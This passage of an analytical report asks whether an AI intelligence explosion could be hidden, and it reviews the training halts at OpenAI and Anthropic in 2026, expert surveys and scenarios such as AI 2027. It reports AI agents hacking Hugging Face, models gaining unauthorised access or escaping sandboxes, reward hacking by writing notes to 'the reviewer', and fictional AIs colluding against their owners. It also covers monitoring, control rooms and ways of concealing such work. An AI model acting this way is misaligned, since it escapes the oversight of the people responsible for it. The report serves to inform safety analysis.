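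The company also lacks some of the information that outsiders lack. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity differs from a whole company's pace. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey by the company provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Even after an attempt has begun, a company could therefore be unable to tell which month it started.

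### The argument for a secret explosion

The fullest argument that a company might go much further is in a speculative essay from 2025. Its author expects that within a few years AI companies will build systems that dramatically speed up their AI research. If this led to an intelligence explosion, the author thinks a company could keep it secret even if no government took over the project. The author calls this outcome "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

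One motive for secrecy is to prevent theft, since a hostile state that stole such a system could quickly catch up. The measures that prevent theft would also keep everyone else from learning what the system can do. A company might also hide that it was pulling ahead, because the news could push its competitors to try harder. It might also fear that its own government would slow the work, shut it down or take control of it. A government that supported the project might want secrecy too, as it would for most large military projects.

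McCandlish's explanation for the redactions closely fits the motive about rivals. Anthropic's decision concerned a report it had invited, so the decision is evidence that companies will hide the causes of a speed-up, but not that they would hide the speed-up itself.

Hundreds of people can seldom keep a secret for long, and a project to build superhuman AI would normally employ at least that many. The essay argues that secrecy would be easier in an intelligence explosion because AI would do most of the work. Its author imagines a human researcher on a secret North Korean military project who can't leave the site, faces regular interrogation and works under constant surveillance. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they would cost little with AI workers because an owner can read everything an AI writes, question it at length, erase its memory and prevent it from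 leaving.

A company could start by giving AI the jobs of junior staff and moving those people to other teams, since a wave of departures would attract attention. It could use AI to monitor every office computer for attempted leaks and to keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive work. It could also divide the remaining researchers into isolated groups and have AI assistants give each person only the information their task required. A few scientists might then direct thousands of AI workers while most of their colleagues did not know how fast the work was going.

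An intelligence explosion is much easier to keep secret if few people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If 3,000 people know, the chance that nobody leaks it in a year is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only 100 know, the chance is about 90 per cent over a year and almost 98 per cent over three months.

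Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading developer will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. A developer could then limit knowledge of the work to a few people, but the growth alone wouldn't reduce the number who know. In October 2026, Anthropic's human researchers were still in charge of the work, and many of them knew enough to answer METR's questions.

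AI workers can also give a secret away. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and at first nobody noticed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September, a coalition of AI researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI agents had also attacked a software service in May. The essay assumes that AI workers stay where their owner puts them and do whatever their owner wants. If some of them get out and interfere with other people's computers, the victims have a reason to find out who owns them.

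### How a company would pay for it

A company that conceals its best product still has to pay for chips and electricity. The essay gives a plausible cost of $70 million to $2 trillion for an intelligence explosion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. The main case lies mostly above the full range's geometric midpoint of about $12 billion.

Private investors have paid for projects of that size before. The Channel Tunnel cost $21 billion in today's money, and three energy companies funded the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia themselves. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But unlike investors in a tunnel, the backers of a secret AI project would have to either trust its managers without knowing what they were buying or be let in on the secret.

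A company could partly avoid this problem by selling weaker models that cost less to run, while keeping the best for research. It could give limited access to a better model to a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, or compete with those firms directly. A government could also pay for everything, but some officials would then have to know about the project.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and competition for investors gave them a reason to advertise their progress. In September, OpenAI claimed that its latest internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The need for money therefore makes complete secrecy harder, but a company can impress investors with a result like this without letting anyone use the model or revealing how it got the result.

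### Objections to the argument

The essay also concedes that powerful models might have to learn from large numbers of customers, which would force a company to release them, and that foreign intelligence services, especially China's, would probably find out about a secret intelligence explosion anyway. Their finding out would weaken one reason for secrecy, though the public might still not learn of the explosion.

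One reader disputed the argument's assumptions about the market. If cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, a small lead isn't worth much, and a company has less to gain from hiding it. The reader expected any sudden gains to come from the largest developers. If only one or two firms were capable of them, governments would know whom to watch. The reader also thought the experience so far was strong evidence against secrecy, but acknowledged that this could change quickly.

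The author replied that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at the same time, and that the argument worked about as well for several as for one. That seems right about motives, since a company with rivals has more to hide, but it is less clear about the chance of keeping the attempts secret. If each of three companies had an independent 70 per cent chance of keeping its attempt secret, the chance of all three doing so would be only 34 per cent. After the first leak, journalists and governments would also start looking for the others.

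Rumours already spread between AI companies. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI had its model work on a mathematical problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had solved it. The rumours didn't have to be true to prompt this, just as the German bomb programme helped drive the American one even after the German programme had stalled.

### Whether a whistleblower would be believed

An employee who wanted to expose a secret attempt would have to convince people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. According to the essay, if the employee said that an AI was massively accelerating research, the public might dismiss it as hype. Evidence that an AI had already done harm would be more persuasive. Pointing to enormous data centres would prove little, because companies are building them openly.

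Readers of the essay suggested better evidence: the AI's own research, logs of it working without human help, or a large amount of internal correspondence. Another reader thought a company might spread false leaks so that nobody would trust a real one. After the discussion, the author became slightly more optimistic about whistleblowers and advised potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see and whom they would tell.

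The warnings of September 2026 partly tested what insiders can achieve by speaking out. On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) describes how other researchers at the company supported him and how the heads of five AI companies called for slower development. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax". The insiders got attention but couldn't make the government accept what they said.

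Coxon and his colleagues gave their judgement of a danger rather than documents about a hidden project. METR's report two months later relied on internal data, and thezvi writes that it led many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner. Their surprise puzzled him, because insiders had been saying much the same in public for some time. As an outside organisation with access to the data, METR seems to have persuaded people whom the insiders hadn't, even though readers couldn't see most of the evidence. But METR had that access because Anthropic invited it, and a company that wanted to hide an attempt would have no reason to invite outsiders in.

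### A hidden site and a hidden use

Outsiders might find an AI project without help from insiders. Power use, satellite images, chip sales, staff movements and ordinary spying could all reveal a secret data centre. If a project needed 100,000 chips, and each drew 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw 150 megawatts. A state could disguise such a site, but it would be hard to conceal that it exists. In a satellite image that accompanies the essay, a football field looks small beside one of OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

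A known company could avoid the problem by running the attempt in data centres that everyone can already see. These look much the same from above whether the chips inside are used to serve customers or to do AI research. Most of the construction would happen before the intelligence explosion, when it would look like normal growth.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that each of the five kinds of evidence has an independent 30 per cent chance per year of exposing a hidden site. The probability that at least one does so within *t* years is

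*P* = 1 − 0.7⁵ᵗ

If a known site is used secretly, outsiders learn nothing new from power use, satellite images or chip sales. Only two of the five signals remain, staff movements and spying, so the exponent falls from 5*t* to 2*t*. The 30 per cent is an assumption, so only the comparison between the columns below is informative.

| Time available for detection | Hidden site | Hidden use of a known site |
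|---|---|---|
| Three months | 36% | 16% |
| One year | 83% | 51% |
| Three years | 99.5% | 88% |

Even this table understates the advantage of a known site. A hidden site might take three years to build and fill with chips, and outsiders could discover it at any time before it is ready. An established company using a known site has to conceal only the attempt. If the attempt lasts three months, the fair comparison is between 99.5 per cent and 16 per cent.

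The five kinds of evidence would not be independent. If a state passed off its site as an ordinary commercial data centre, that one story could explain the power use, the buildings and the chips. Counting those three as a single sign lowers the chance of discovery over three years from 99.5 to 96 per cent. Investigators who found a site would still have to learn what its owner was using it for. The Soviet biological weapons programme similarly used medical work as a cover.

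For a known site, outsiders could estimate how much computing power a company's customers use and treat the rest as internal. They would need to know how many requests the company handles and how much computing each one takes. Suppose they estimate that customers use 40 per cent of the company's chips, but the true figure could be half or double that. Internal use could then be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and the company could double it from 35 to 70 per cent without leaving that range. The company could also switch its customers to smaller models, which would free chips for research without any visible loss of service.

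### How long secrecy could last

An attempt that needs more and more hardware should become harder to hide. Its owner would have to order chips, secure electricity and deal with suppliers who talk to other customers. If it went on to build chip factories, whole countries would be involved. A long attempt also gives staff more time to leave and spies more time to find a way in. The essay's author is mainly concerned with an explosion that lasts a few months, and doubts that society would notice and respond in that time.

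Growth through software alone leaves far fewer traces. If a company made its AI thirty times as efficient on the same chips, its buildings would look the same in satellite photos and its electricity bill might not change. Eventually the company would probably want to use the improved AI, and an unexplained run of inventions or profits would attract attention. It could delay that attention by releasing modest improvements at the usual intervals, so that its public models stayed on the old trend. If customers asked about a better model, it could claim that the new one was still too unreliable to release.

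Complete secrecy is therefore most plausible for a short attempt by a company that already has its chips, and least plausible for a newcomer that has to build everything out of sight. Partial secrecy is easier, because people can know the company, the building and even the model's codename without knowing how fast the work is going. The public waited more than two months, from Anthropic's risk report in August to METR's review in November, to learn how close the company was to its threshold. A two-month takeoff could begin and end within such a delay.

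## AI training runs and releases that were halted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their AI development in 2026 for safety reasons. Both companies were automating their research at the time, so these halts are the closest thing yet to someone stopping an intelligence explosion. None is a confirmed case of that, because people still did most of the research. The halts show what has made a developer stop, how much of its work stopped, and how soon it started again. In every case the company made the decision itself.

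### OpenAI's summer pause

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model and to early evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking skill that OpenAI calls Critical. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

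A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

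OpenAI also added tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the work, Fortune (2026) reports.

OpenAI then tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the result doesn't show that two weeks' work caused the improvement.

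Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that a fixed delay matters less than whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that standard, the summer pause may have been too short, because OpenAI had another incident 23 days after restarting the large run.

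### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning at about the same time. On 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August.

Anthropic responded by suspending its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These environments are simulated settings in which unreleased models attempt tasks. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Training in other environments could continue. Meanwhile, the company built a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks escape attempts. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning,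 but some environments still needed human review or a better version of the classifier.

Anthropic had also interrupted its work twice earlier in the year. In February it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had started to leave notes for "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from a copy of the model saved before it had learned this.

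In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were adding new ones faster than anyone could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. In a wider security effort that began the same month, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers also temporarily left model training.

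An outsider would have had almost no chance of noticing a three-day rollback or a freeze on changes, so there were probably more halts in 2026 than the public knows about. Staff may also have sometimes seen a similar warning and carried on. Companies have little reason to announce such cases, so the known cases can't show how often a warning leads to a halt.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI had also restricted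 its own use of these models. This halt was therefore wider than the one in the summer.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. Some AI agents therefore kept working while the most advanced training was stopped. OpenAI also disconnected its frontier models' training environments from the live internet.

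The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

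OpenAI has since built what it calls a control room. IT之家 reports that the control room can stop the output of the models used in research within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch. A company that wanted to abort an attempted intelligence explosion would need something similar, because thousands of AI agents could do a lot of work while staff shut down projects one by one. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop.

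### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised or how it reported its work to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Shelving the earlier release didn't require OpenAI to stop any research.

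GPT-6.2 may well reuse the pretrained base model of the shelved GPT-6.1, with further training. Two months is a short time to pretrain, adjust and test a new model, and OpenAI had stopped its frontier training for part of that time. Further training might also correct the faults OpenAI named in GPT-6.1 without a new base model. But OpenAI may already have had a different base model in preparation.

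Anthropic had held back a model for longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That lead was in what customers could use, not necessarily in research.

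### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment first.

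Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

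Amodei did not intend the delay as a step towards giving up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development down, and calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay is hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, since the three unreleased models that METR reported had only recently finished training.

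The best evidence that Anthropic postponed something is the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to pretraining, and Tech Trenches notes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. But postponing one training run by six weeks may set a company back by less than six weeks, especially if its researchers keep running smaller experiments.

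### Why none of these was an aborted attempt

None of these halts meets the definition of an aborted attempt, because AI was probably not yet doing most of the research at either company.

If AI had been doing most of the research, the same halts would have had very different effects.

| Halt | Length | Likely effect on an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Slower progress, since models could train in other environments |
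| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Slower progress, since AI could still write code and run small experiments |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A near stop, since the pause also covered internal use of the best models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Little or none, since the model could still do research inside the company |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | A later next generation, while existing models kept working |

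The September pause would have come closest to interrupting the feedback loop. If a company stops only training, its AI researchers can still design the next model, analyse old results and improve the software that runs them. They might run out of useful work without new training runs, but probably not within two weeks.

Cancelling a release could help hide an attempt at an intelligence explosion if a government took the cancellation as a sign that the work had stopped.

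OpenAI's two pauses were also short, and the company resumed the work each time. Even if AI had been in charge of the research, the pauses would only have interrupted the attempt, because an attempt that its owner restarts after 11 days is effectively still the same one.

### What rivals did during the halts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could gain much on the other during the summer, because both had paused some of their training. On 20 September OpenAI began a pause that Anthropic did not join. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1.

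The training dates METR obtained are better evidence than these launches, and they suggest that Anthropic may well have been training a frontier model during OpenAI's 11-day pause. The launches don't show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, because Opus 5.5 must have finished most of its training before OpenAI stopped.

During Anthropic's delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", so at least one other developer kept releasing models while it believed its feedback loop was starting.

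The halts caused little delay by the usual measure of progress. Scores on Epoch's index rise 14 points a year, so 11 days of progress adds about 0.4 points and six weeks adds about 1.6, both less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. Even if a halt had stopped all of a company's progress, outsiders could not have detected it from the scores.

Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, which is still much longer than six weeks, so a halt of this length could change which American company is first without letting a Chinese developer catch up.

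A halt would set a company back much further in an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast, a company that stopped for six weeks would lose about 16 points. The companies' willingness to stop in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether they would stop then. The greater danger might make them more willing to stop, but they would also have far more to lose if a rival carried on.

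### What was left after each halt

A halted AI project keeps nearly everything it needs to continue, including its chips, its code and the data from earlier experiments. In February, Anthropic rolled back to its last good checkpoint and lost only three days. In August, OpenAI restarted the same large run that it had put on hold. A project may even come back in better shape after a pause, as OpenAI did in October with its repaired security.

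The staff usually remain too. When Anthropic moved people to security work in April, it set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old job, and most teams had met them by early summer. Staff who leave the company may take what they know to a rival.

Ending an AI project for good would take much more than halting it. South Africa needed about two years to dismantle six nuclear warheads, and it could not have rebuilt them quickly. An AI developer can delete a model in minutes, but it would have to find every copy, including checkpoints and stolen copies. Its researchers would still know how to build the model, and the data centre could be used to train another.

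A company that shelves a model but keeps the weights still has to guard them. Someone who stole the model could continue from where its developer stopped, whatever the developer's reasons for stopping. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic made a similar point in November, saying that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

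Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said the companies' next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies, where they could still help build their successors, and no longer training more advanced versions. By 24 November, neither company had announced either step for its whole next generation of models.

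## What experts, written scenarios and strategy games suggest

Many AI researchers expect companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, and experts are split over how many developers will be able to build the most advanced AI. Hardly anyone has asked them whether an intelligence explosion would come as one attempt or several. Written scenarios and strategy games often include several attempts, but mostly because their designers chose to include them. None of this shows how often several attempts would happen, because a survey shows what people believe, a scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, and a game shows how people act under its rules.

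### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most relevant expert study. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits.

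Twenty of the 25 experts gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That is hard to reconcile with the other counts, because even adding the six with mixed views to the ten who expected internal use gives only 16. The count of ten is safer, since Field and colleagues print the instructions they gave Claude for sorting the answers to this question.

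The most common reason for expecting internal use, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Some interviewees worried that rivals would train their own models on the outputs of a released one. A PhD student expected companies to do this themselves, selling cheaper models trained from a big one that they kept for internal use. The shortage of compute came up in 10 interviews. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste.

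The main argument for release was money, which came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said people overrate the chance of secrecy because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, researchers thought a government might step in to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves, and one predicted that the FBI would raid them. If AI were already doing most of the research, such a raid could cut short an intelligence explosion. In three interviews, people suggested that the knowledge might spread anyway, through spying, staff who change jobs or other teams that make the same discovery.

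In these interviews, "internal" generally meant withheld from customers and the public, but not necessarily from the government, so the ten who expected internal use were not predicting a secret intelligence explosion. Events since then fit both sides of the argument. In November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models better than anything the public had seen, and it released a new leading model within days of this becoming news.

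The interviews also covered what might make an attempt stall. Researchers named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch's tests a year later found a similar weakness. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

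Field and colleagues write that only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a consequence of automated research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) overstates this when it reports that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, since someone can be comfortable speculating about an event without expecting it.

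Concentration of power came up in only six interviews. One former company researcher feared that the first developer to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. A current company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement working, and expected a gradual change that people could observe. But gradual progress could still happen in just one company. None of the 14 interview questions was about how many projects would automate their research, so the study can't show which view is more common.

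The sample was not random, as ten participants came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups have incentives to lean the way they do, because academics can lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously and companies gain investors by promising one. A professor from China said that AI companies there cared about applications and making money, and that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away. If so, a Chinese company could be only a few months behind on the benchmarks and still have no plans to attempt one. But this is one person's impression from 2025, and Chinese companies' aims may have changed since.

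### How many developers experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, came closer to asking about numbers. It surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents used a slider to place 2035 between a world where two or three actors can build frontier AI and one where dozens can do so independently.

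Respondents were almost evenly split, with 46 per cent leaning towards concentration and 54 per cent towards wide distribution. Only 10 per cent put the slider near the middle, and the answers clustered towards the two ends. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. If more compute and data keep producing better models, frontier AI will stay too expensive for most developers, but a much cheaper method would allow many more to take part.

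The slider had no position for a single actor. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that one project would win could only choose the end marked "two or three", so the survey doesn't show how many respondents expected a singleton. The slider also had no label for the situation in August 2026, when eight developers were within about six months of the lead. Being able to build frontier AI in 2035 is also different from attempting an intelligence explosion, because dozens of countries might acquire that ability years after the first explosion was over.

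Most of the respondents were foreign policy specialists rather than AI specialists. Of those who gave their field, 17 per cent worked in AI or computer science research. Sixty-one per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group. That gap doesn't explain the overall split, because counting the three main age groups equally would have raised the share expecting concentration only from 46 to about 49 per cent.

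The experts agreed much more about rules. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, on a slider whose far end was described as each major country running its own competing system. This supports the rival view's claim about incompatible attempts, at least as far as expert opinion goes. More than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would bring the rules closer together. Over 60 per cent thought that an accident, or the nationalisation of a leading AI company, would leave fewer actors able to build frontier AI. A plurality thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a wider binding treaty.

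Larger surveys don't cover the number of projects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts published in 2026, includes the centralisation of power among its risks, but defines it as power held by "certain entities or groups", which could mean one company or several. The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about dates. The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the newer edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, that date moved to 2042. The researchers gave those answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026.

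Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the same survey also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. Two questions that sound fairly similar thus produced answers 56 years apart. A survey that asked directly about several attempts might be just as sensitive to its wording. About 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the survey probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to know whether their employer is planning an attempt.

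### AI 2027 and a version with closer rivals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, 2025), the most widely discussed scenario of an intelligence explosion, has two main projects. OpenBrain, an American company, dominates the field at home. DeepCent, a state-backed Chinese company, steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027 and builds on it. By autumn, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is doing the company's AI research, and the company finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. DeepCent is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

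| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| How many projects | Two, one American and one Chinese | Two, after OpenBrain takes over the computing power of its American rivals |
| How secret | OpenBrain keeps its best systems internal, Chinese spies know about them, and the public learns of the danger from a leak | The same up to the leak, after which OpenBrain brings in outside researchers |
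| How an attempt stops | Neither stops | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and restarts from an older model |
| Who ends up with power | One AI that the American and Chinese systems design together, which kills nearly everyone | A small American committee, after its AI makes a deal with the Chinese one |

Neither ending of AI 2027 includes an attempt that stalls or is stopped for good. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to an earlier model and continues the same project. Anthropic did something similar on a far smaller scale in February 2026, when it went back to a saved copy.

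In the Race ending, the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other and could never have merged their projects themselves. Their AI systems do it for them by jointly building a successor that serves the systems' own goals. If AI systems could make such deals, hostility between owners would not be enough to make two attempts incompatible. The story assumes that they could, but gives no evidence for it.

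Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario's timing as roughly their mode, the single most likely outcome, and their median date for AGI was somewhat later. Even the most likely scenario can be improbable. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, would have about an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to check for gaps but also less probable.

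When the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The team later became less cautious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from November 2026, cites "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a new forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. These checks are mostly about speed, so the scenario could still be wrong about the number of companies even if it is right about the year.

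The group has itself questioned whether one American company would dominate. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and tells a version of the story in which this continues. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. This version also reconsiders the shutdown of Agent-4, which OpenBrain can simply carry out in the Slowdown ending.

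A one-month lag is short today but long at the speed the original scenario reaches, where Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A rival still one month behind at that point would be missing about four years of progress at the old pace, and DeepCent, two months behind, would be missing more than eight. Three American companies could therefore all make attempts and still end up with very unequal AI, so the change from one company to three affects who takes part more clearly than who wins.

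### What people do in strategy games

In strategy games, people play the part of the companies and governments in these stories. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build radically transformative AI. It started in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more rigid game in 2019. Players represent the United States, China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

Facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years reported that players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. They also reported that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of the race. These are the facilitators' impressions, and there was no comparison group that played under different rules.

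Under the rules, every session begins with several projects, because all the players are trying to build the same kind of AI. Such a game can show how competitors behave towards each other, but not whether there would be competitors. The players also know which other teams exist. They may hide their plans, but they can't be surprised by a secret project.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses a different format, in which players advise the US president during a crisis involving advanced AI. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers one scenario, about a virus designed with AI, which had 119 participants in ten sessions, or about 12 per session. They included senior government officials, analysts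 and specialists.

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to a split intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. Players first hear from US intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company has passed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI and wants direct government support.

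The players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to get better at finding out what developers at home and abroad were doing. But they didn't have to do the hardest part of detection, because in the scenario intelligence agencies had already found the Chinese programme and the American company had come forward by itself. The test would have been harder if the company had told nobody or the agencies had missed the Chinese programme.

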